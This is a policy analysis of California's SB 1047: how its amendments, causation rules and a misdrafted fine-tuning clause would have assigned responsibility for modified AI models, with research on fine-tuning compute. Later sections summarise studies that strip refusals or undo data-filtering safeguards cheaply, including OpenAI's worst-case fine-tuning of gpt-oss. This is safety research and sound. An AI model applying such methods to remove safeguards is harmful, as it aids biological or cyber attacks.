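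The bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was not softened in the same way. It did not mention reasonable care, so a developer that had tested diligently could in theory still have violated it. In practice, a court would probably have judged the risk by what the developer knew or should have found out. The amendments did change the ban's wording from a risk that a model or derivative "can" cause or enable a critical harm to a risk that it "will". A developer could now argue that a harmful use was unlikely, and not only that the model was incapable of it.

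### Harm the original developer did not materially enable

In July, the bill defined a critical harm as one that a covered model or derivative had "caused or enabled". The 19 August version changed this to "caused or materially enabled" and excluded harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.

The first change concerns the model's part in the harm, so a chatbot's developer would probably not be responsible for harm caused by a group that used it only to translate messages. The second concerns the developer's own part, so harm that came directly from a derivative might still fall outside the bill if the original developer's acts had made no material difference.

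Calvin illustrated the exclusion with a bad actor who turns a safe covered model into a highly dangerous one. If that person could have built the dangerous model just as easily from scratch, he wrote, ordinary tort law would not treat the original developer as having caused or materially enabled the harm. He said the amendment made clear that the bill was not meant to override that principle. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described this as a question of "but-for cause" and predicted that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway.

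Few attackers would fit Calvin's example exactly. A covered model cost more than $100 million in compute to train, and only someone with the resources of a large company or a government could just as easily have spent that. For anyone else, downloading the finished model saves an enormous amount of work. The example fits better if the original model's size contributes little to the danger, for instance because a small model trained on the same harmful data would have been as useful to the attacker.

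A likelier dispute would have involved substitutes. Suppose two companies each publish a covered model of about the same ability, and an attacker modifies one of them. Under a simple but-for test, the first company's release made no difference, because the attacker could have used the other model. The same would be true of the second company if the attacker had chosen its model. Taken literally, the test would excuse both companies, and each new open release would reduce the legal risk of publishing the next one. The bill's text did not use the phrase "but-for" and left courts free to avoid this result. In the spring, a supporter had wanted to compare only with models already known to be safe, which would have prevented one dangerous release from excusing another.

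The exclusion partly restored the marginal-risk test that the Assembly's privacy committee had removed in June, because developers could again argue that their model had added little risk.

A related amendment was less favourable to original developers. The July text excluded harms from information publicly accessible from other sources. The August text extended this exclusion to information from a derivative, but limited it to information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain elsewhere. Calvin's example was a model that draws together obscure virology papers to help someone make and release a biological weapon. Each paper may be public, but only a specialist could find and combine them, so the harm would count. An original developer whose model had been fine-tuned on such papers could not have defended itself merely by showing that the papers were public.

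According to Calvin, the amendments also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. A weak plan for testing derivatives would therefore not have led to a fine by itself. The state could still ask a court for an order, and the Future of Life Institute gave the example of requiring a developer to reduce an unreasonable risk before continuing to distribute a model commercially. Such an order would have been useful for open-weight models mainly before their weights were published.

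### How companies and critics judged the changes

In a letter to Newsom the week before the Assembly's final vote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the amended bill "substantially improved" and concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, according to techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. Anthropic had helped shape the amendments, so it was not a neutral judge of them. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* listed the $10 million exception among the changes. It also reported that Google and Meta disapproved of the bill and that Andreessen Horowitz loudly opposed it.

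Some critics thought the amendments did not go far enough to stop the bill from stifling startups and open-source projects, according to SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*. This objection seems weak for startups that only modify models, because they had no duties if they spent less than $10 million on compute, and no regulator could lower that threshold.

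The criticism was stronger when made on behalf of those who publish large models. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had asked for a broader definition of open-source models, but the 19 August version of the bill deleted the definition. The open-source community kept its one seat on the supervising board, which grew from five members to nine. A company such as Meta gained an easier legal standard and a better defence on causation, but the $10 million test did not help it as an original developer, because it still had to consider what others might do to its weights.

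## Who would have been responsible under the final text

Responsibility for a modified model would have depended on how the enrolled bill defined a covered model, a covered model derivative and a developer. These definitions make clear whether most modifiers would have been responsible, but they often leave the original developer's responsibility unclear, partly because the August amendments introduced a drafting mistake. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court ever interpreted it, and any conclusion that goes beyond its plain words is an inference about what a court would have done.

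Under the California Legislature's final text, a new covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of over $10 million. Whoever did the training or fine-tuning was the new model's developer and had to take reasonable care over the model and its derivatives. The four kinds of derivative were unchanged from June: unmodified copies, copies modified other than by fine-tuning, copies fine-tuned within a limit, and copies combined with other software.

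The cases below assume that 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, so one dollar buys 10^18 FLOP. In every case but the last, the original model has open weights and took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or $120 million, to train. Whoever is "responsible" for a model owes duties of care over it but is not automatically liable for any harm it causes.

| Case | Is the modifier a developer? | Is the original developer responsible for the result? |
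|---|---|---|
| A startup spends $50,000 on fine-tuning | No (text) | Yes (inference, against the literal words of one clause) |
| A firm spends $40 million on 4 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning | Yes (text, apart from one loose phrase) | Not for the new model as such, but perhaps for what its own model contributed to a harm (inference) |
| Two unrelated firms add 2 × 10^25 FLOP each in turn | Neither is (text) | Probably (inference) |
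| A company only adds tools or other software | No (text) | Yes (text) |
| Someone trains a 5 × 10^25 FLOP model further with 6 × 10^25 | Probably (inference) | No (text) |

### The $50,000 fine-tune

The startup's $50,000 buys 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is one six-hundredth of the compute threshold, and is one two-hundredth of the $10 million minimum. So the startup is not a developer and has none of a developer's duties.

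The bill's sponsors intended the original developer to remain responsible for light fine-tuning, and the startup's fine-tuning is about as light as commercial fine-tuning gets. But the clause on fine-tuned derivatives includes only copies fine-tuned with compute "not exceeding three times 10^25" FLOP, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, the clause excludes the startup's version because its fine-tuning stayed under the compute limit but cost less than $10 million. The version is not a new covered model either.

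| Fine-tuning compute | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost over $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Neither | Derivative of the original |
| Above 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Neither | New covered model |

The drafters made a logical error in defining derivatives. A fine-tuned copy had to pass both a compute test and a cost test to become a new covered model, so a copy that failed either test should have counted as a derivative. The drafters reversed the compute test, from "at least" to "not exceeding", but left the cost test unchanged.

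Read literally, the clause applies only to fine-tuning runs between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP at the assumed prices. Oddly, the original developer would be responsible for a stranger's $20 million run, which it could hardly have imitated before release, but not for a $50,000 run, which it could have tried in an afternoon.

Cheaper compute would have further reduced what the clause covered. If 10^26 FLOP cost less than about $33 million, no run within the compute limit could cost more than $10 million, so no fine-tuned copy would count as a derivative under this clause. The commentator thezvi expected prices to fall that far by the start of 2027.

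Cheaper compute also matters for the lower left cell of the table. Suppose 10^26 FLOP costs $20 million and a firm uses 4 × 10^25 to fine-tune a covered model. The run costs $8 million, which is too little to create a new covered model, but it uses too much compute for the result to be a derivative. Deleting the misplaced cost test would not have solved this, because the run would still be over the compute limit. The bill should have defined a derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning either stayed within the compute limit or cost no more than $10 million.

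### Where the mistake came from

The June text did not have this problem because it used compute alone in both definitions. Every fine-tuned copy of a covered model was therefore either above or below the threshold. The clause was still sound in July, when Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024) described the limit on fine-tuned derivatives only in FLOP.

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) shows that the faulty wording was already in the 22 August print. The legal blog network LexBlog reported that the amendments of that date appeared to change only the make-up of the Board of Frontier Models, which suggests that the error entered in the 19 August print, when the drafters added the $10 million test to the definition of a covered model. They probably pasted the same words into the derivative definition without reversing them. The wording also appears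 in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial transcription in a collection of AI policy documents, so it is not a slip in one copy of the bill.

The clause that would have applied from 2027 contained the same mistake. The Government Operations Agency could not have corrected it, because the agency could change the compute threshold but not the cost test.

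Law firms described the clause differently when they summarised the bill for clients in September. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeated it almost word for word without comment. Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech, wrote that fine-tuned derivatives had to use "at least" 3 × 10^25 FLOP costing more than $10 million. This reverses the compute test and describes a new covered model instead of a derivative. Pillsbury (2024) left out both limits, so that any fine-tuned covered model was a derivative. The answer for each of the runs below depends on which version is used.

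| Version of the clause | $50,000 run | $20 million run (2 × 10^25 FLOP) | $40 million run (4 × 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled words, read literally, as in Davis Wright Tremaine | Not a derivative | Derivative | Not a derivative |
| Inside Global Tech | Not a derivative | Not a derivative | Derivative |
| Pillsbury | Derivative | Derivative | Derivative |
| What the sponsors evidently meant | Derivative | Derivative | Not a derivative |

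These were short client notes, not legal opinions, so the differences may just be loose paraphrasing. The firms were more consistent about who counted as a developer. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) and Morgan Lewis (2024) both tied developer status to the compute and cost thresholds. A small modifier would not have been a developer under any of these accounts.

### Would a court have followed the literal words?

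An original developer facing a large claim could have pointed out that the legislature wrote the cost test into the clause twice, and argued that a court should not read a law that carries penalties more broadly than its wording. This argument would probably have failed.

The evidence of intent, however, suggests that the original developer was meant to be responsible for cheap fine-tuning too. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. thezvi read the August text to mean that the original developer remained responsible for fine-tuning below either threshold. The bill also required courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, and it is hard to think of a purpose served by making a developer responsible for expensive fine-tuning but not cheap fine-tuning.

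The literal reading would also have exempted some of the original developer's own products. Suppose the company that trained the $120 million model spends $2 million fine-tuning it into a customer-service version, which it runs on its own servers. If that version were neither a covered model nor a derivative, the company would not have to report its theft or be able to shut it down. Nothing in the bill's history suggests that anyone intended this exemption.

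A court that wanted to stay close to the text had several ways to avoid the gap:

- It could have read "the cost of which" as describing the 3 × 10^25 FLOP limit and not the modifier's own run. The startup used less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, an amount that would cost $30 million, so its version is a derivative. This works only while that much compute costs more than $10 million. It also sits badly with the definition of a covered model, which has almost the same phrase and where the sponsors clearly meant the cost of the modifier's run.
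- It could have relied on the other kinds of derivative. A fine-tuned copy inside a chat application is a copy "combined with other software", and hardly anyone uses a model without other software. The difficulty is that this would make nearly every fine-tuned copy a derivative, including the $40 million one, and leave the clause on fine-tuning with nothing to do.
- It could have held that the startup's version was still a covered model in its own right, since the model had received more than 10^26 FLOP of training in total. The person who performed that training was the original developer. But the same reasoning would make every unmodified copy a covered model too, although the bill lists those as derivatives.

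None of these is entirely satisfactory, and a court might well have preferred to say that the drafters had made an obvious mistake.

Even if a court had accepted the literal reading, the original developer would have kept most of its responsibility. Critical harms included those that the covered model itself had "materially enabled". If the startup's version had helped someone build a weapon, and most of the relevant ability had come from the original training, the state could have argued that the original model materially enabled the harm, however the startup's version was classified. The developer's tests also had to account for fine-tuning of any size. The literal reading would have mattered more for duties that applied specifically to derivatives, such as taking care that a derivative's actions could be traced to it.

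### The $40 million fine-tune

A firm that spends $40 million on 4 × 10^25 FLOP passes both tests, so it has made a new covered model and is that model's developer.

A firm that fine-tuned downloaded open weights could have argued that the result was not a new covered model. The definition of a covered model refers to fine-tuning "a covered model", but a downloaded copy is a derivative, so the definition, read strictly, would exclude every model made by fine-tuning a download. However, the definition of a developer expressly includes people who fine-tune a derivative, and that provision would be pointless if the result were never covered. A court would almost certainly have read the two definitions together.

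The firm's duties would have started before the fine-tuning did. If a firm planned to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP, liked the results and carried on to 4 × 10^25, it would have become a developer after the point at which it should have had a protocol. The bill had no provision for such a firm, so a cautious firm that expected to come near the threshold would have prepared in advance, even if it planned to stay below.

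The bill also did not specify which training costs would determine the firm's maximum penalty. The cap for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the compute "used to train the covered model". That would be $4 million if only the firm's own run counted, or $16 million if the original training, without which the new model would not exist, counted too. For later violations, the cap would be $12 million or $48 million. The firm would have had the better argument for the lower figures, since the bill used the firm's own spending to determine whether it was a developer. The state could also seek damages, which had no such cap.

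### Did responsibility switch over?

In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that once someone modifying a model met the fine-tuning threshold, responsibility for the model "switches over" to the modifier. thezvi likewise wrote that under the August version, the modifier would be responsible for the resulting model, not the original developer.

The enrolled text supports the first half of that statement more clearly than the second. The modifier becomes responsible. The new model also stops being a derivative of the old one, unless a court counts it as one under the "other software" category. The original developer then no longer has to provide safeguards for the new model or make its actions traceable. But no clause in the bill releases the original developer from responsibility for harm to which its own model contributed.

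Several of the original developer's duties applied no matter how much the model was later fine-tuned. As in the June text, the developer's protocol had to cover post-training modifications of any size and the possibility that someone could use the model to "create another covered model". The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk also had no exception for harm from a heavily modified version.

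The words "create another covered model" could refer to heavy fine-tuning, since the bill defines one kind of covered model as a model "created by fine-tuning" another. They could also refer to using a model as a tool, for example to write the code or training data for a new one. The provision goes back to an April amendment about whether a covered model could modify other models or make new ones, which favours the second meaning. In either case, the original developer would have had to consider heavy fine-tuning, because a separate requirement covered post-training modifications.

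Suppose the original model can help design a pathogen but refuses to. The $40 million firm fine-tunes it on computer code, which inadvertently removes the refusals, and an attacker uses the new model to make a weapon. The firm should have tested for this, and the state could have sued it. But the dangerous ability came from the original training, and the original developer could have found out before release that the model's refusals were fragile. The state would have had a reasonable case that releasing the original model materially enabled the attack.

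Now suppose that the original model knew almost no biology and the firm taught it the subject. The original developer supplied general language skill, which the attacker needed but could probably have found in other models. That contribution looks much less material, and the bill excluded harms that a developer's own acts had not materially enabled. On this reading, the original developer's responsibility depends on what caused the harm, and the threshold matters less than the committee's phrase suggests. Similarly, thezvi thought it would make little difference if regulators set the fine-tuning threshold absurdly high, because it would be clear that the original developer had not materially enabled the final model.

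However, there is a good argument that the original developer would not have remained as responsible for heavily fine-tuned models as before. The legislature deliberately kept these models off the list of derivatives, which would have done nothing for the original developer if its responsibility had stayed the same. It also makes little sense to require two companies to run the same safety programme for one model, particularly when one of them has never seen it.

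A partial transfer of responsibility probably fits the whole text best. The modifier takes on the full set of duties for the new model, and the original developer keeps the duty it had when it released its own model, to take reasonable care over what that model might foreseeably lead to. Both could then be sued over the same attack, and each would be judged on its own conduct. For a first violation, the original developer's maximum penalty would be $12 million, a tenth of what it spent training its own model.

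This is an inference, and a court might have read the threshold as transferring all responsibility. One sentence saying whether the original developer remained responsible would have settled the matter.

### Two firms in turn

Under the August rule, only a modifier's own compute counts, so if two unrelated firms each add 2 × 10^25 FLOP to the same model, neither is a developer. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* did not explain who would be responsible for the resulting model.

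After the first run, the firm's version is clearly a derivative of the original, even on the literal reading, because the firm spent $20 million and stayed within the compute limit. After the second run, the model has received 4 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning at a cost of $40 million. The definition of a developer counts one person's compute, but the definitions of a covered model and a derivative do not mention who did the work. If a court added the two runs together, the result would be a new covered model with no developer, and it would no longer be the original developer's derivative.

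A court would more likely have counted each run separately. The amendment was meant to protect the second firm from the consequences of fine-tuning it might not know about, and nothing suggests it was also meant to release the original developer. The twice-modified model would then still be a derivative, and the original developer would be responsible for it even though unrelated parties had spent a third as much on it as the developer had. The developer would owe only reasonable care in anticipating what those parties might do.

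### Tools, filters and edited weights

Connecting a covered model to a search engine, a database or a robot arm does not count as fine-tuning, so the resulting version is a derivative however much a company spends on it. A company could spend $50 million on software around the model without becoming a developer, while one that spent $31 million on fine-tuning would have all of a developer's duties.

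The final text quite clearly would have made the original developer responsible for the version of its model with tools. When testing the model, the developer would therefore have had to consider what it could do with common tools as well as on its own.

The exclusion for combined software, added in July, limited this responsibility. It would have applied if, for example, a criminal group already had a program that could attack a power grid and used a covered model only to translate the program's menus. The exclusion would not have applied if the model had found the weakness that the program exploited.

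The definition of fine-tuning also leaves out some changes to a model's weights, because it covers only adjusting them "by exposing it to additional data". A person who edits the weights directly to stop a model from refusing requests, without training it on anything, has arguably not fine-tuned it. The edited copy would then be a derivative under the category for other modifications, however much compute or money the edit took. That fits the sponsors' general approach, since such edits are usually cheap and the original developer can try them before release.

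### A model that starts below the threshold

In the last case, the original model was never covered. One company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP for $50 million and publishes it. An unrelated company trains it further with 6 × 10^25 FLOP for $60 million. Training the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and cost $110 million in total, which is enough for a covered model.

The first company would have had no duties. Its own model was too small to be covered, and the final model could not be a derivative because it was not a copy of a covered model.

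The second company's position is much less clear. The bill uses "fine-tuning" only for covered models and their derivatives, so the company's work does not qualify and the $10 million test does not apply. It could then be a developer only by "training a model using a sufficient quantity of computing power and cost". If the whole 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP counts, the model is covered, and the second company is the natural developer because its run took the model over the threshold. If only its own 6 × 10^25 counts, it is not a developer, and either the model is not covered or, as in the case of the two firms, it is covered but nobody is responsible for it.

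The purpose of the bill favours counting all the compute used to train the model, which is as large as one that a single company trained from scratch with the same compute, and presumably about as dangerous. But the sponsors had just decided that people who fine-tune covered models should not have to count anyone else's compute, and the second company could fairly object to being treated worse for starting from a smaller model. A court would probably still have treated the second company as a developer, because that company could work out the total compute if the first company published its figure, and because a different ruling would encourage companies to build large models in two stages. If the two companies had planned it that way, the bill would probably have treated them as one person because they were acting in concert.

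The cost test adds another uncertainty, because the bill used compute prices "at the start of training" and this model's training started twice. If prices halved between the two runs, the second would cost $30 million and the total would be $80 million, too little for the model to be covered. At the prices when the first company began, the same training would cost $110 million and the model would be covered.

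## What experiments and compute data say about a fine-tuning threshold

Better drafting could have closed most of the gaps in the enrolled text, but the threshold also depended on two assumptions about AI models. The first was that the compute used to modify a model fairly indicates how much more dangerous it becomes. The second was that the original developer could anticipate modifications made with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, since it stayed responsible for the resulting models. Research since 2023 is strong evidence against the first assumption for small modifications. The second has held up better, though mainly for modifications that use far less compute than the threshold.

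### What 3 × 10^25 FLOP buys

A common rule of thumb puts the compute for training a language model at six FLOP per parameter (another word for a weight) per token. When the model processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the threshold therefore corresponds to about 12 trillion tokens:

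3 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 405 × 10^9) ≈ 1.2 × 10^13

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is a model of this size, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The model was too small for the bill to cover. To reach the bill's fine-tuning threshold, a modifier would have had to use almost four-fifths as much compute as Meta used to train it.

Newer model designs make the threshold look even higher. Many large models now use only some of their weights for each token, so they need less compute than their size suggests. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the same rule, training it from scratch took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the compute that SB 1047 allowed a modifier.

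### Large gains from little compute

While the bill was in the legislature, there was already evidence that modifications that used little compute could greatly improve a model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training and expressed each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain". A technique has a gain of 5 if it raises a model's test score as much as using five times the training compute would. Most of the techniques had gains above 5 and some above 20, while the fine-tuning involved typically took less than 1 percent of the original training compute.

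For example, teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools took about 0.1 percent of the original compute and produced a gain of more than 20 on some tests of facts and mathematics. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which involves no fine-tuning, produced a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests.

For a covered model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 1 percent of the training compute is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or one twenty-fifth of the bill's threshold. The technique in the review that used the most compute, fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text, took about 10 percent of the original training compute. For this model, that would be about 40 percent of the threshold.

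These figures are rough, since Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were also often narrow, and a model that becomes much better at arithmetic does not become more dangerous to the same degree. Still, the review is good evidence that compute is a poor measure of how much a small modification has changed a model. Researchers had also found by then that people can weaken a model's safeguards at low cost, sometimes unintentionally, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) recounts.

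Compute is more informative about very large modifications. General ability rises fairly predictably with training compute, so a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP will probably change a model a lot. That change won't necessarily make the model more dangerous, since a company could use that much compute to teach it forty languages.

A weak link between compute and danger at the low end was tolerable under SB 1047 because the original developer remained responsible for cheap modifications. If nobody had been responsible below the threshold, these findings would have nearly invalidated it. Instead, they made the bill more dependent on the second assumption, that the original developer could foresee such modifications and do something about them.

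### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

The most direct test of that assumption came from OpenAI in 2025. Before the company published the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. That budget is below the bill's $10 million minimum, so under SB 1047 the original developer would have been responsible for whatever this attacker produced.

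The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. For biology, the model answered specialist questions using a web browser. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. The team then compared the model's results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and open-weight models from other companies. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

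Fine-tuning improved gpt-oss substantially on many biology tests, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored below it on the others. On outside tests, it was about level with o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model. However, on most of OpenAI's tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss without the extra training.

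The cybersecurity training improved performance very little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many linked steps, none of the models succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or stopping too early, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

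According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

This testing is close to what SB 1047 would have required of the developer of a covered model, and it shows that a well-resourced company can do it. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and further training on the kinds of documents OpenAI had filtered out might have added more capability. They did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably understated what those could do. OpenAI also used the same training system it uses for its own leading models, an advantage many publishers lack.

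The result also became dated quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by November 2026, an open-weight model called GLM 5.3 had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each in a controlled test. The general skills that gpt-oss lacked had improved, but not because someone fine-tuned gpt-oss on hacking puzzles. This supports the bill's choice to focus on the original training run. It also means that a developer's test is good evidence about modifications at the time of release but weaker evidence about what people will do with the same weights two years later, with better tools and data.

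OpenAI's comparison with other open models can also hide a rising total risk, because when similar models are always available, each new release looks like a small addition. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned of this problem with the comparison and recommended that publishers also consider absolute risk.

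Worst-case testing has since become a common recommendation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes it as a necessary step before an open-weight release and recommends that developers consider a range of possible versions of their model. The changes it lists for testing include removing some of the weights, editing weights directly and merging two models. Many of these take little or no training compute, so they would fall below a fine-tuning threshold.

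### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

A developer that foresees a dangerous modification still has to prevent it or decide not to publish. For years, safeguards meant to last in open weights failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried removing dangerous knowledge from the data before training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first filtered out documents about potentially dangerous biology, using a list of keywords and, in one variant, a second program that checked the flagged documents.

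The filtered models did much worse on questions about such biology and about as well as before on everything else. They also resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. That fine-tuning took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, less than a two-millionth of SB 1047's threshold.

O'Brien and colleagues wrote that this was not much in absolute terms. They thought the harder part for an attacker might be collecting good data, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. SB 1047's cost test did not include that expense. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, and no safeguard the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

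Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later estimated, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, that an attacker with a suitable dataset could undo the *Deep Ignorance* data filtering with less than $100 of compute. They also ran experiments on models with up to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost ability with at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about $80 of compute.

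In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and during training they regularly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. An adjusted model with about a billion parameters needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to match an ordinary model on medical papers, compared with 0.10 million for a model with filtering alone. This improvement was twentyfold, but it was only threefold for their smallest model. On medical exam questions, the adjusted model remained worse than the filtered one even after considerably more fine-tuning.

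All of these models were tiny by the bill's standards, so fine-tuning compute is more useful when expressed as a share of each model's original training compute. The table applies the same shares to a covered model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Experiment | Fine-tuning as a share of original training | Same share of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Fraction of the bill's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, largest attack tested | 0.055 percent | 6.7 × 10^22 | 1/450 |
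| Maiwald and colleagues, recovery in the largest model | 0.25 to 0.42 percent | 3 to 5 × 10^23 | 1/100 to 1/60 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, recovery on medical papers in the largest model | 0.01 percent | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1/2,500 |

Nobody knows whether these shares would hold for models thousands of times larger. If an attacker instead needs the same amount of text whatever the model's size, the shares are even lower. Fine-tuning a 405-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens takes about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/40,000 of the threshold. On either assumption, someone could undo the best known safeguards with less compute than the threshold, and the original developer would remain responsible.

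This only partly supports the second assumption. The original developer can anticipate such attacks, because it can carry them out itself for a small fraction of what it spent on the model. But if the attack succeeds, the developer has no reliable way to make published weights safe. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists resistance to harmful fine-tuning as an unsolved problem.

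### Open models and post-training runs since the veto

In 2024, SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold was far above the compute used in almost all open-source development. Nearly half of the large models that Epoch AI tracked had downloadable weights, but most of those had taken 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP to train. Even 10^24 FLOP is a thirtieth of the threshold.

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. By mid-2026, the largest known training run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading language models was growing about fivefold a year.

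Open-weight models seem to have stayed below 10^26 FLOP for longer. None of the models above that threshold in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had open weights at the time. The largest open-weight release as of July 2026 was Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). Only 104 billion of them are active for each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Training such a model with 10^26 FLOP would have taken about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Kimi K2's developers used. Kimi K3 is therefore probably below the threshold, although a very large amount of later training could have pushed it over.

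If so, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 would not have been a covered model, and SB 1047 would have placed no duties on its developer or on anyone who modified it. This weakness differs from the one critics feared in 2024. Developers have learned to get more ability from each FLOP, so the models that fall below a fixed compute threshold become more capable every year. The bill's dollar minimums would have limited how far the state could correct for this.

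Modifications may also be getting larger. When Davidson and colleagues wrote their review, fine-tuning was nearly always tiny compared with the original training. Reinforcement learning can be much bigger because the model generates its own practice material. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Kimi K3's developers ran reinforcement learning in 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which the model could attempt tasks.

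That number allows only a rough estimate of the compute. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes six more. If each sandbox hosted one attempt of 100,000 tokens, the whole run would have used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a seventh of the bill's threshold. At 700,000 tokens per attempt, it would have reached the threshold. A rich company that did the same to someone else's covered model could therefore have become a developer under SB 1047. But it could have disputed the count, because the bill's definition of fine-tuning did not specify whether the compute used to generate attempts should be included.

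Such a run would still be expensive. Maiwald and colleagues assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip costs $4 an hour and runs at 34 percent of its peak speed. At those rates, 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 25 million chip-hours and costs about $100 million. A large customer would probably do better. At $2 an hour and 40 percent of peak speed, the cost is about $42 million, and newer chips may lower it further. But both figures are higher than Jack Clark's 2024 estimates imply, and far above $10 million. They do not show the expected collapse in prices, which would have made the dollar test the binding one.

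Much of the range below the threshold remains untested. At the $4 rate, $10 million buys only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could have afforded at most a tenth of the compute below which SB 1047 kept the original developer responsible. Few companies could replicate a stranger's $50 million fine-tuning project before releasing a model, and a court applying reasonable care would hardly have expected them to. In that upper part of the range, the original developer's responsibility would have had little practical effect, and the modifier would not have been responsible.

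### The case for a threshold

Despite these problems, a compute threshold is hard to replace because developers can apply it before training, when their duties under SB 1047 began. At that point, a company can estimate its compute from the size of the model and the amount of data, but it cannot know how dangerous the result will be. Williams and colleagues, who compared many possible criteria for regulating modifiers, noted that improvement in a model's abilities is probably a good proxy for some risks, but that nobody can measure it until after the modification.

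A high threshold also spares small modifiers. Williams and colleagues reported that the Hugging Face website alone hosts over 900,000 models, many of them modified versions of others. No regulator could check safety tests from all of their makers, but only a few companies can spend tens of millions of dollars on fine-tuning.

Williams and colleagues argued that a good criterion should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many people. A compute threshold is easy to measure and, if it is high enough, does not cover too many people. But it tracks risk poorly because it misses modifications that use little compute. A modifier can also game it by stopping just short of the threshold or finding a method that uses less compute. Any number chosen will also be somewhat arbitrary.

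### Rules based on risk

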